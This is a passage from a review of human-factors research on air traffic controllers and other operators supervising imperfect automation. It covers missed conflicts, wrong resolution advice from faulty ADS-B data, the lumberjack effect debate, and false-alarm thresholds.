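Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman isolated the effect of monitoring in an experiment published in 2001. Controllers handled the same simulated traffic in two ways. In one, they found conflicts and resolved them by instructing the pilots. In the other, pilots kept their own aircraft apart, and the controllers only had to click a button when they saw a conflict coming. Eighteen controllers took part, but the detailed figures in *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, an unsigned summary of the experiment, appear to come from 14 of them.

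On average, the controllers reported a conflict 251 seconds before the loss of separation when they were in control and 197 seconds before when they were monitoring. The difference came from heavy traffic (17 aircraft on average), where monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes. In moderate traffic (11 aircraft on average), monitoring caused no delay. Controllers missed 65% of the conflicts in heavy traffic and 15% in moderate traffic, and being in control did not significantly affect how many they missed. It did not significantly affect their workload either, possibly because it made monitoring easier but added the effort of resolving conflicts.

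These controllers had no conflict aid, so they can't have been complacent about one. An aid that finds and resolves conflicts gives its operator a similar monitoring job, so some of the delay that people blame on complacency may come from monitoring itself. But the result for heavy traffic is less certain than it looks, because it leaves out the 65% of conflicts that controllers missed.

Claudatos analysed data from eight retired controllers. Software took over routine tasks such as handoffs, but the controllers still had to find conflicts themselves. They took longest to find them when they had the software and traffic was lighter, at present-day levels. Claudatos suggested that they may have had too little to do. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, by contrast, the delay appeared only in heavy traffic. Both results could be right, since boredom and overload can each slow a search,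 but eight people are too few to show that the difference between the studies is real.

### Experienced controllers and one missed conflict

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave fully qualified controllers a conflict aid in simulated Free Flight. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid missed one conflict late in the scenario. Controllers detected the same conflict better when they worked without the aid.

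The manual condition was needed to show how experts would have done without the aid, because even they miss many conflicts in this kind of traffic. Both conditions used the same conflict, so an unusually difficult pair of aircraft can't explain the difference.

The researchers also recorded eye movements. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less with the aid than without it. This fits the idea that they had left part of the search to the aid, and makes it less likely that the whole effect came from looking at the conflict without noticing it. We would also want to know whether the controllers who found the conflict had cut back their looking by the same amount. If they had, less time on the radar display wouldn't distinguish them from the controllers who missed it.

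The eye movements can't show why these controllers looked at the radar less. They may have expected the aid to be right, or they may have spent the time looking at the aid's own information. An aid that shows its predictions in a separate place takes up some of the controller's viewing time even if the controller doesn't trust it.

Thackray and Touchstone's students, by contrast, found nearly as many missed conflicts with an aid as without one. An early failure had reminded them that the aid could miss a conflict. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers had no such reminder, which may explain the difference, but the two experiments also differ in many other ways. The 2005 experiment had only one failure, so it can't show whether controllers would have found a second missed conflict more easily.

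### Adding a second aid

If controllers look less when an aid is working for them, a second aid that shows them where to look might help. Researchers at the University of Western Australia tested this in 2025 with 192 participants in simulated air traffic control. One aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left participants to resolve the conflicts. The other resolved conflicts by itself. Some participants had only one aid and some had both, and each participant encountered one failure.

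| Aids available | What failed | Participants who missed the failure, compared with those who had the resolving aid alone |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving | Resolving | (baseline) |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points more |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 percentage points more |

When the highlighting kept working, participants noticed that the resolving aid had failed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the resolving aid. When both aids failed, participants did worse than if they had never had the highlighting.

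The table gives only differences between groups, but these imply a minimum miss rate for the worst group. At least 8% of the people with the resolving aid alone must have missed its failure, because another group's miss rate was 8 points lower. The miss rate with highlighting alone was 42 points higher than with the resolving aid alone, so at least half of that group missed the conflict.

Highlighting can help or harm because it changes which pairs of aircraft people examine. Suppose the display shows eight aircraft, which make 28 pairs, and the highlighting aid marks three of those pairs. A participant who checks only those three will soon notice if the resolving aid has failed to deal with one. But if the highlighting aid misses a conflict, that conflict is among the 25 pairs the participant isn't checking. Someone with only the resolving aid has no marks to follow and probably spreads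 their attention more evenly.

This doesn't explain why people with highlighting alone did so much worse than people who had both aids and lost both. Neither group got a highlight for the critical pair. Perhaps those with highlighting alone had less time to look at the rest of the display, because they had to resolve every conflict by hand.

The rarity of the failure may also have mattered. In Griffiths and colleagues' 2025 experiment on trust, the highlighting missed six of 30 conflicts. Students who used it resolved about as many of those six as students whose aid acted by itself. Unlike people facing their first failure, the students with highlighting had seen it fail repeatedly, which gave them a reason to keep checking unmarked pairs of aircraft.

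The value of adding highlighting depends on how often it fails at the same time as the resolving aid. For every 100 failures of the resolving aid, highlighting prevents about 8 misses if it always works and adds about 15 if it always fails. These effects balance when highlighting fails in about 35% of those cases. This cutoff is rough because it uses estimates from one experiment and doesn't account for the 23.6 seconds.

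Aids that share a source of data could easily fail together more often than that. If one program finds the conflicts and passes them to both aids, neither aid will respond to a conflict the program misses. The *Royal Majesty*'s two position estimates went wrong together for the same reason. Duplicate systems can also share a cause of failure, as Shorrock and Straeter (2004) point out in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, a report for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

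### Controllers whose aid often misses

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared reliable and imperfect aids in traffic that included aircraft whose pilots handled their own separation. With the reliable aid, controllers found conflicts sooner and more successfully than without it. With an imperfect aid, their performance fell significantly, and they became more confident in working without it. Their trust ratings didn't differ between reliable and imperfect aids. As in the 2025 experiment on trust, the ratings poorly indicated how well people coped with failures.

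Some of the imperfect aids tended to miss conflicts and others tended to raise false alarms. Controllers did slightly worse with the aids that missed conflicts, but the difference was only marginally significant. Rein and colleagues give figures from a later paper by Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), which also studied certified controllers. An aid that caught 67% of conflicts and raised no false alarms improved performance by 0.07 standard deviations over working without an aid. An aid that caught every conflict, but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts, improved performance by 0.49 standard deviations. Only the second result was statistically significant. The aid that caught every conflict was also right more often overall, so the difference can't be attributed to the type of error alone.

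An aid can find two-thirds of the conflicts and still hardly help if controllers look less carefully for the rest. Suppose controllers find 80% of conflicts without an aid. If they deal with all the conflicts the aid marks but find only 40% of the others, their total is again 80%. The 80% is an assumption, and with few controllers the experiment could have missed a real benefit. But the example shows that a small overall effect can hide a large drop in detection of the conflicts the aid misses.

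A controller with an aid like this would soon learn that it misses conflicts. Knowing this evidently isn't enough to make up for the misses, perhaps because the controller still doesn't know which of the unmarked pairs to examine.

### Professionals and students

Most of the large experiments use students, who are easier to recruit than controllers. Whether their results apply to controllers depends partly on how much skill at spotting conflicts helps when an aid fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, measured this skill by asking people to judge whether pairs of aircraft would reach a crossing point close enough in time to conflict. They then had the same people supervise aids that partly or fully detected and resolved conflicts. When an aid failed, those who had judged the pairs better intervened faster and more accurately.

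That suggests professionals should find more of an aid's missed conflicts than students would in the same conditions. But the skill test left much of the variation in people's responses unexplained, and an expert could lose the advantage of skill by searching less. In a hypothetical case, a student who examines the critical pair 80% of the time and recognises the conflict in 70% of those cases finds 56% of such conflicts. A controller who examines the pair only 50% of the time and recognises the conflict in 95% of those cases finds about 48%.

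Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 results are consistent with this. Their controllers were fully qualified and detected the conflict better without the aid, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference. Experience doesn't make people immune to the effect. It might make the effect smaller, but we can't say by how much because none of these experiments gave the same missed conflict to both controllers and students.

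Professionals also manage their work in ways that students may not. Claudatos describes a simulation by Lee, Mercer and Callantine in which retired controllers dropped less essential tasks when they expected traffic to build up, then returned to them when it eased. Dropping these tasks should leave more time to look for conflicts in heavy traffic. But an experienced controller may decide that checking an aid that has always been right is one of the less essential tasks.

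Experiments with simulated Free Flight may also underestimate what professionals can do. The controllers in the 2001 experiment weren't used to airspace without fixed routes, and the researchers thought that practice might reduce the drawbacks of monitoring. In a familiar sector, a controller knows which crossings usually produce conflicts and can check them even when the aid gives no alert. Students don't have this knowledge, so an experiment in unfamiliar airspace probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

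### How closely the simulations resemble operations

Shorrock and Straeter drew on earlier research and interviews with thirty air traffic staff at European control centres to describe how people recover from system disturbances. Their framework covers the context and cause of a problem, the problem itself, its effects, the recovery and the outcome. Recovery includes detecting, diagnosing and correcting the problem. Most experiments on missed conflicts concentrate on detection. Once a participant has noticed the conflicting aircraft, the diagnosis is usually obvious and one instruction resolves the conflict.

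Disturbances in working systems are more varied. Shorrock and Straeter include everything from spurious output to the complete loss of a function, and components that work correctly on their own may interact in unexpected ways. A controller who notices one missed conflict may therefore have to check whether the aid has missed others or the radar data are wrong.

They also warn that average reliability can mislead, because it may not hold in particular conditions. Suppose 1% of conflicts involve an unusual type of climb, and an aid misses 10% of those but no others. It detects 99.9% of conflicts overall. A controller who has seen it handle thousands of ordinary conflicts has learned almost nothing about how it handles the unusual ones. A controller who knew about the weakness could concentrate on the few risky pairs of aircraft. An experimenter who makes the aid fail on an ordinary pair can't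 reproduce this situation.

Controllers using working systems may also have a backup. In the United States, a conflict that Conflict Probe misses may still trigger Conflict Alert two to three minutes before the loss of separation. The controllers who were only monitoring in the 2001 experiment gave an average of about 3.3 minutes' warning, not much earlier than Conflict Alert would have. This backup reduces the harm from a miss, but it leaves less time to resolve the conflict and may give controllers another reason not to search for conflicts themselves.

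Aircraft also lose separation when the aid has not malfunctioned. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) studied controllers' eye movements at work to explain incidents over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 in which the conflict detection tool had worked as designed. They suggested that examining the tool's potential conflicts may leave controllers less time to look for conflicts themselves. For example, a controller with 60 seconds to spare who spends 10 seconds on each of four potential conflicts has 20 seconds left for the rest of the traffic.

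This supports the idea that an aid can draw attention away from conflicts it doesn't show, and it comes from real operations rather than experiments with planted failures. It doesn't show that the tool caused the incidents, because controllers also lost separation before such tools existed. To estimate the tool's effect, researchers would need to know how many conflicts controllers found in time with the tool and how many they would have found without it.

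Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, had twenty professional controllers handle dense simulated traffic for 24 minutes, and 17 of them provided usable data. For the first eight minutes, the controllers had several aids, one of which resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds and marked the aircraft with a clock symbol. The researchers removed the aids for the next eight minutes, then brought them back with faults. The conflict solver now marked some aircraft as managed without resolving their conflicts, which is more misleading than giving no alert.

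The clock symbol gives a controller who trusts it a reason to ignore such a pair, whereas an ordinary miss gives no information about the pair. The experiment could have shown how quickly professionals notice the failure, but its performance measure doesn't record whether they did. Once a minute, the researchers used an on-screen window to ask the controllers whether they were satisfied with how they were managing the traffic. To calculate performance, the researchers divided an expert's rating of the controller by the controller's own rating, then divided the result by the time the controller took to answer.

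Controllers can score higher on this measure by rating their own work lower. Suppose two controllers each get a 4 from the expert and answer in 2 seconds. If one gives himself a 4 and the other gives herself a 2, he scores 0.5 and she scores 1.0. The faulty phase also always came last, so the controllers had been working for longer by then. To find out whether the controllers detected the failures, the researchers would need to record how soon each one first acted on an unresolved pair and compare that with how soon the same controller acted on similar pairs without the aids.

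## Air traffic control: when the recommended solution is wrong

When an aid misses a conflict, the display shows no warning. Wrong advice usually concerns a real conflict, so the controller has to check the proposed solution as well as the warning.

### Why bad advice is hard to refute

A controller can confirm that two aircraft are in conflict by comparing one pair, but confirming that a new heading is safe requires comparing the aircraft's new path with every other aircraft nearby. With 11 aircraft on the display, those ten comparisons would take 100 seconds at 10 seconds each. A controller with 30 seconds to answer can make only three. An experienced controller would check the most likely conflicts first, which is better than choosing three at random. But the advice draws attention to the original pair, and the danger may come from a third aircraft.

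A quick check also leaves more risk than one might expect. If an aid's advice is right five times in six, then of 12 recommendations, ten are good and two are bad. A check that passes all the good advice but catches only half of the bad lets 11 recommendations through, and one of them is still wrong.

Accepting advice is usually less work than rejecting it, because a controller who rejects it has to think of another solution. Accepting wrong advice is an error of commission. Unlike a missed conflict, which would have existed without the aid, a wrong instruction can create a conflict between two aircraft that would have passed safely. If the instruction also resolves the original conflict, the controller has good reason to consider the matter closed and look elsewhere.

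### From a late position report to a bad instruction

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, studied wrong advice that comes from bad data. Many aircraft use a radio system called ADS-B to broadcast their position, along with information that radar can't supply, such as their planned waypoints. An aid that recommends headings and speeds needs this extra information, so it may calculate from the broadcasts while the controller's display still plots aircraft by radar.

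The two sources can disagree because the broadcast position lags behind the aircraft when the radio frequency is congested or messages arrive late or not at all. Borst and colleagues cite field studies that found errors of up to 7.5 nautical miles, the distance an airliner flying 8 nautical miles a minute covers in about 56 seconds.

The aid in their experiment came with a solution space diagram, a picture of the available solutions. When the controller selects an aircraft, a ring appears around it, and each point in the ring stands for a combination of heading and speed. Every nearby aircraft blocks off a triangle of combinations that would lead to a loss of separation, and anything outside the triangles should be safe. Closer aircraft have wider triangles, and each triangle points roughly towards the aircraft that causes it. If that aircraft's broadcast position is wrong, its triangle appears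 in the wrong place, and some blocked headings look open.

An error in an aircraft's broadcast position can lead an aid to recommend a collision course. For example, an aid might test a turn that would take one airliner out of a conflict but onto a track that crosses a second airliner's track at right angles. Both aircraft fly at 480 knots, and both would be 40 miles from the crossing point, so they would collide there. But the second aircraft's broadcast position lags by 7.5 miles, so the aid places it 47.5 miles from the crossing point. The aid calculates that the two will pass 5.3 miles apart, which is legal, and recommends the turn.

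The controller can catch this error because radar shows the second aircraft's true position, and the triangle doesn't quite point at it. But in the example, the two aircraft are 57 miles apart when the aid gives its advice, and the triangle is off by only about 5 degrees. Borst and colleagues estimate that nobody would notice a 7.5-mile error by eye at more than 50 miles. Three minutes later, the aircraft are 23 miles apart and the triangle is off by about 11 degrees. That is easier to see, but only two minutes remain before the collision.

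In crowded traffic, the triangles also overlap, so the controller can't easily tell which aircraft each belongs to. Borst and colleagues therefore tested an extra feature that highlighted an aircraft when the controller clicked on its triangle, and highlighted the triangle when the controller held the cursor over the aircraft.

### What 16 people did with the faulty advice

The participants were students and staff in aerospace engineering at Delft University of Technology. They knew the diagram from earlier experiments or courses, but none had worked as a controller. Eight had the explicit links and eight had only the plain diagram.

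Participants supervised an aid that recommended a way to resolve a conflict or cleared an aircraft to its exit point. Each recommendation stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, while the participant rated their agreement with it and clicked to accept or reject it. If they neither accepted nor rejected it, the aid carried it out. The experimenters had scripted the recommendations but told participants that a computer was generating them. They also warned participants that position errors could occur, and had shown them two during ten training runs.

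Each run lasted 195 seconds, at three times real speed, with a new recommendation every 45 seconds. Four runs counted towards the results, two with orderly traffic and two with more complex traffic, and one run in each pair contained a fault. In a faulty run, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its true one throughout, which made three of the four recommendations wrong.

| Recommendations | Two runs without a fault | Two runs with a fault |
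|---|---|---|
| Conflict resolution, right | 4 | 0 |
| Conflict resolution, wrong | 0 | 6 |
| Exit clearance, right | 4 | 2 |

Borst and colleagues added three runs with no recommendations, partly to make failures seem rare. Faults were fairly uncommon when counted by runs (two in seven), but only 10 of the aid's 16 recommendations were right, and only 4 of the 10 for resolving a conflict. The aid was therefore much less reliable than those in most of the experiments on complacency. The result is better evidence of how well people can detect bad advice than of how they respond after a long run of good advice.

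Participants accepted most of the correct advice but also much of the wrong advice. Only three of the 16 rejected all or nearly all of the wrong advice, and two accepted every wrong recommendation they received. The group with explicit links rejected more wrong advice than the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement ratings were significantly lower in the faulty runs, so participants seem to have sensed a problem more often than they rejected the advice. Borst and colleagues compared runs with and without a fault, but not how participants handled advice before and after discovering one, so the experiment can't show whether a discovery made them more careful.

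The experimenters measured diagnosis by asking participants to think aloud. Participants had to identify the aircraft with the faulty position and explain that its broadcasts were lagging behind the radar. In complex traffic, significantly more people with the explicit links did so, although the evidence is modest (*p* = 0.046, with eight people in each group). In orderly traffic, there was no significant difference.

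Borst and colleagues cite a study by Burns (2000) of sensor failures in process control, in which people noticed failures fastest when the display showed related information separately, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when it showed the information together. In the Delft experiment, some participants wrongly concluded that the faulty aircraft was off to one side of its track, which would have made the recommended turn slightly too large or too small but still basically sound. They accepted the advice, adjusted it by hand, and had to intervene again when the real problem appeared.

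### Accepting advice to take over from the aid

Many participants clicked "accept" for a different reason. The simulator let them control an aircraft by hand only after the aid had issued a recommendation for it, whether they accepted or rejected the advice. Ten of the 16, including most of those with the explicit links, treated the recommendations as a way to get control. They studied the traffic as soon as a run began, answered the aid when it offered advice, and then controlled the aircraft as they preferred. They may have chosen "accept" more often because that button was above "reject".

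They did this whether or not the aid was faulty. Participants gave about 20% more commands than they needed to in the faulty runs, and about 55% more in the runs without a fault, when they could have left much more to the aid. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of whether they believed the advice. Someone who accepted a wrong turn and immediately replaced it with a safe one had dealt with the failure, but was counted as fooled by it.

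In the orderly traffic with a fault, the people with links examined significantly more aircraft and took longer to answer. Borst and colleagues had expected the links to save effort by reducing the number of aircraft people needed to examine to check each recommendation. The links probably had the opposite effect because they showed people more ways to solve each conflict, which gave them less reason to accept the aid's solution. The people with links also used speed changes more than the other group. Some were frustrated that they couldn't solve a conflict by moving an aircraft for which the aid had issued no advice.

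Displaying more information to help operators recognise bad advice may also lead them to override good advice. Whether that matters depends on what they do instead. Extra commands take up a controller's radio time and attention, and each one is another chance for a mistake. But controllers who stay involved in the traffic may be better placed to notice a failure. The Delft experiment can't settle this because its participants could not control aircraft freely.

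Controllers may also reject correct advice because it isn't what they would have done. In a study by Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli, 34 controllers worked with a machine-learning aid whose advice varied in how closely it matched each controller's own way of solving conflicts. The match affected how often they accepted the advice and how they rated it. Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), examined the same idea. If controllers judge advice partly by its familiarity, a wrong recommendation in their own style may be especially hard to catch. An experimenter could test this by planting errors in both familiar and unfamiliar advice.

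### Advice that creates a second conflict

An aid can also give bad advice from good data, for example by recommending a manoeuvre that resolves one conflict but creates a second with a different aircraft. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016) tested this kind of mistake with 24 people, half in medium traffic and half in heavy traffic. Everyone did the task without an aid, with a reliable aid, and with two versions of an unreliable one. The second conflict came soon after the recommended manoeuvre in one version and later in the other.

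The aid improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual control at both traffic levels, even when it was unreliable. Participants trusted the unreliable aid less but depended on it just as much. Their awareness of the traffic did not decline. Trapsilawati and colleagues concluded that such an aid is worth having as long as its reliability stays above the level at which imperfect aids stop helping, which earlier research had put at roughly 70%.

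These results are averages over good and bad advice, though. Suppose controllers resolve 94% of conflicts when the advice is right and 64% when it is wrong. If one recommendation in six is wrong, they resolve 89% overall, only 5 percentage points below their rate with a perfect aid. An experiment with 12 people at each traffic level could easily miss that difference, even though the rate was 30 points lower when the advice was wrong.

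In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) combined two of Trapsilawati's experiments, with 48 participants in all, to examine how people handled an aid's first failure. Participants worked through several blocks with a perfectly reliable aid, and then its advice was wrong in one trial out of six (83% reliability). They resolved far more conflicts with correct advice than by hand, but their success rate fell sharply when the advice was first wrong.

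As a possible remedy, the experiments also gave half of the participants a vertical situation display, which shows the aircraft from the side, with altitude on one axis. A radar display shows the traffic from above and gives altitudes only as numbers, so a controller who receives the advice "climb" has to compare numbers to find out what the aircraft would be climbing into. Trapsilawati, Chen and Wickens (2021) reported on the combination of automated advice and the vertical display in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*. According to Wickens, the vertical display improved performance slightly when the advice was right and prevented much of the drop in performance at the first failure. It also helped people answer questions about the state of the traffic, most of all when the aid was fully reliable.

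The size of this benefit is uncertain. The comparison rests on about 24 first failures with the vertical display and 24 without. The 2016 experiment had 24 participants, and if they were the group without the display, the two groups came from separate experiments and may have differed in other ways. Wickens says all 48 people had experience of air traffic control. *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017) reports that both the aid and the vertical display helped novices as well as professionals, which is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on one kind of participant.

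The vertical display could expose the bad advice because it showed the true position of the aircraft that the aid had overlooked. In the Delft experiment, by contrast, the diagram and the advice used the same faulty broadcasts, so a participant who checked the advice against the diagram alone would see a comfortable gap where the aid proposed to send the aircraft, and only the radar positions could show that the gap was false.

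### The higher tree and the harder fall

An aid that decides or acts should help people more than one that only informs them, as long as it works, but leave them less able to cope when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect. Wickens's title refers to the analogy behind the name, in which a higher tree falls harder and its height stands for the degree of automation.

The main evidence is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2013), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As automation increased, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, though less consistently. Situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These declines were most likely when the aid went from helping people analyse information to choosing an action for them. In air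 traffic control, that is roughly the step from highlighting a conflict to recommending a solution.

Wickens's explanation is that people look less at a process when an aid is running it, and remember and understand less about actions they didn't choose. He notes that the link with situation awareness in the meta-analysis was weak but statistically significant, and that a correlation doesn't establish the cause.

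An experiment he and colleagues ran at the University of Michigan shows the effect directly. Participants moved a simulated robotic arm, modelled on one that NASA uses for training, past obstacles to a target. Some steered by hand, some steered with the help of an orange line showing the correct path, and others supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After practice, they completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, the experimenters supplied wrong coordinates, so the path led into a table, and the warning that should have sounded near obstacles also failed.

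On the first six trials, people worked faster and more accurately with more automation. On the seventh, when the aid failed, those using the autopilot did worst, with the arm hitting the table or entering a forbidden zone most often. Those who followed the line by hand had gained from the aid on normal trials and lost very little when it failed. Both groups were shown the same wrong line, so the difference was probably that people steering by hand had to watch where the arm was going.

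Even if the effect is real, less automation is not always the better choice. Suppose that, compared with an aid that only highlights conflicts, one that recommends solutions raises controllers' success rate by 5 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 40 points when it fails. The gains and losses cancel if the aid fails one time in nine. If it fails less often, it prevents more losses of separation overall than the simpler aid. If the aid only saves effort when it works, someone has to decide how much saved effort is worth one additional loss of separation.

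Trapsilawati's experiments don't test the lumberjack effect in air traffic control, as Wickens acknowledges, because they included no failures of a lower-level aid for comparison. Other experiments with conflict aids have given mixed results. In Griffiths and colleagues' work, students responded later to failures when the aid acted by itself, but participants at the University of Western Australia missed many more failures when the aid only highlighted, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

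### The challenge from nuclear operators

Most of the experiments in this debate used students or simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the predicted trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure with expert operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room of a nuclear power plant. They did not find the trade-off, and they argued that the evidence for it in complex work had always been weak.

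In a response to David Kaber, another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning had also tabulated separately the meta-analysis's experiments from complex work settings, and had questioned its method. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, ranked the results by whether they differed significantly, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of conditions in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If three aids of increasing automation produce steadily worse responses to failure, tau is −1. If one of the three pairs shows the reverse, tau is −1/3.

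Ranking results by statistical significance discards the size of the effect. A small experiment in which automation doubled the number of missed failures might not reach significance and would then count as no difference, while a very large experiment with a trivial difference would count in full. The meta-analysis can therefore suggest the direction of the effect but not its size, which a designer needs for the kind of calculation above.

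Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They objected to the choice of automation, to how Jamieson and Skraaning had assessed situation awareness, and to the lack of a measure of routine performance, without which nobody can observe a trade-off. The experiment might also have had too few participants to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect. These are reasonable grounds for not treating the experiment as a refutation, but they don't make it evidence for the effect. Wickens also co-authored the meta-analysis and the Trapsilawati experiments, so much of the case for the effect comes from one group of collaborators.

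Measuring whether expert operators have lost track of an automated plant is hard. Slides published by SINTEF (2018), a Norwegian research organisation, describe how Jamieson and Skraaning measured this in plant operators. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and the operators supported it when systems failed. A process expert watched each crew and pressed a button when they judged that the crew had fallen "out of the loop". The researchers combined these judgements with performance scores, measures of situation awareness, video, simulator logs and interviews, and sorted the events into possible, probable and true cases.

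This strict procedure guards against counting every slow response as a loss of awareness, but it may miss a crew that lost track without showing it. The operators were also new to automation that controlled the whole plant. If people stop checking automation only after it has worked well for a long time, these operators had probably not reached that point.

The argument resumed in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson published a taxonomy of automation failures. One critic again called their case against the lumberjack effect unsupported, citing methodological limitations and conceptual errors. The critic also thought the taxonomy focused on how automation and people can fail, with too little on the barriers that keep a failure from becoming an accident. For example, an aid's wrong advice leads to a collision only if the controller, any independent alert and the pilots all fail to prevent it.

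Another commentator was more sympathetic and discussed what a null result can show. When few experts are available, finding no significant difference may mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Bayesian statistics can help to separate these cases by comparing how likely the data are under each hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis is that 80% of crews will catch a failure whatever the degree of automation, and the other is that only 50% will catch it when automation is high. If seven out of ten crews with high automation catch it, that result is about 1.7 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. This is very weak evidence against a harmful effect, although a conventional test would find no significant departure from 80%.

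The same commentator found that the taxonomy had overlapping definitions and no clear account of cause and effect, but saw it as a useful guide for future experiments. Researchers in this debate have mostly compared degrees of automation using one kind of failure each: wrong coordinates for the robotic arm, a missed conflict or a faulty position report. Operators may handle a missed conflict best at one degree of automation and bad advice best at another. To test this, an experimenter would have to make both a lower-level and a higher-level aid fail in each of these ways, with operators who had long used them successfully.

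## False alarms: how a warning threshold makes failures look frequent

An aid's designers can partly choose which kind of failure operators will see. A conflict aid warns the controller when the evidence that two aircraft will lose separation passes a threshold. The aid misses some conflicts if the threshold is high, while a low threshold lets it catch nearly all of them but also produces warnings about many pairs that would have passed safely.

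As in the earlier example, a wind error can turn a predicted gap of 7 miles into a real one of 4.6. An aid that warns only when the predicted gap is below 5 miles will miss this conflict. An aid that warns whenever the predicted gap is below 8 miles will catch it. This second aid has a lower threshold because it needs less evidence to warn, but it will also warn about every pair of aircraft that it correctly expects to pass 6 or 7 miles apart. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers typically set the threshold low because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

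### How many warnings are real

The positive predictive value of an aid is the share of its warnings that are real:

positive predictive value = correct warnings / all warnings.

Suppose an aid examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are in conflict. It detects 99% of the conflicts and raises a false alarm for 1% of the safe pairs. On average, it gives 9.9 correct warnings and 99.9 false ones, so about 91% of its warnings are false even though it classifies 99% of the pairs correctly.

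The value is low mainly because conflicts are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs were in conflict, the same aid would give 990 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so 92% of its warnings would be real. Accuracy over all pairs is a poor guide, since an aid that never warned would be right about 99.9% of the pairs in the first example. Rein and colleagues recommended further study of positive predictive value as a measure of conflict aids, although they had found no reliable relation between it and an aid's benefit.

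Some researchers use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of safe pairs that trigger a warning (1% in the first example), and others use it to mean the share of warnings that are false (91%).

Designers can move the threshold without improving the aid's predictions. The table below shows the effect of moving it on the same 10,000 pairs. The table applies signal detection theory to the aid, whose threshold works like an operator's response criterion.

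| Conflicts caught | Conflicts missed, out of 10 | False alarms | Warnings that are real | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 71% | 99.95% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 100 | 9% | 99.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 590 | 1.7% | 94.1% |

Moving from the first row to the second adds about 107 false alarms for each extra conflict caught, and moving from the second to the third adds about 5,400. If each false alarm takes 10 seconds to check, each extra conflict requires 18 minutes of checking in the first case and 15 hours in the second. Preventing a collision would be worth 15 hours of checking, but only if controllers keep checking carefully through thousands of false alarms. Controllers would also have found some of those conflicts without the aid.

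Designers can also change how far ahead the aid predicts, because longer predictions are less certain. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation in which controllers worked with a shorter look-ahead time for conflict alerts. The agency had long wanted fewer nuisance alerts, especially around airports, but had no hard data to guide a change in timing. A shorter look-ahead should reduce false alarms but leaves controllers less time to resolve a real conflict.

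### Compliance and reliance

In 2001, Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an aid's warnings, from reliance, which is taking its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. False alarms give operators reason to doubt the warnings, so they should comply more slowly or less often. Misses give them reason to doubt the silence, so they should rely on it less and check for themselves. If the two responses are independent, false alarms should not affect what operators do while the aid is silent, and misses should not affect how they respond to a warning.

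In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched a set of gauges for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no aid, another had a perfect aid, and the other two had aids that were 60% reliable. One of these imperfect aids raised three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other raised one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers told pilots which kind of error to expect more often.

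| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

For the group with no aid, the delay runs from the start of the failure. For the others, it runs from the warning.

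Most of this fits Meyer's account. Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures watched the gauges more than anyone else but looked immediately when it warned them. Pilots whose aid mostly raised false alarms were slow to look. But they spent about twice as much time on the gauges as pilots with the perfect aid, even though their aid missed only one failure. The researchers suspected that false alarms had made these pilots distrust the aid in general.

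Busy pilots seem to have done worse with either imperfect aid than with no aid. This isn't surprising, because both aids were less than about 70% reliable, and aids below that level tend not to help. The detection rates are rough, though, because each pilot met only ten failures, and only some of those came at busy moments.

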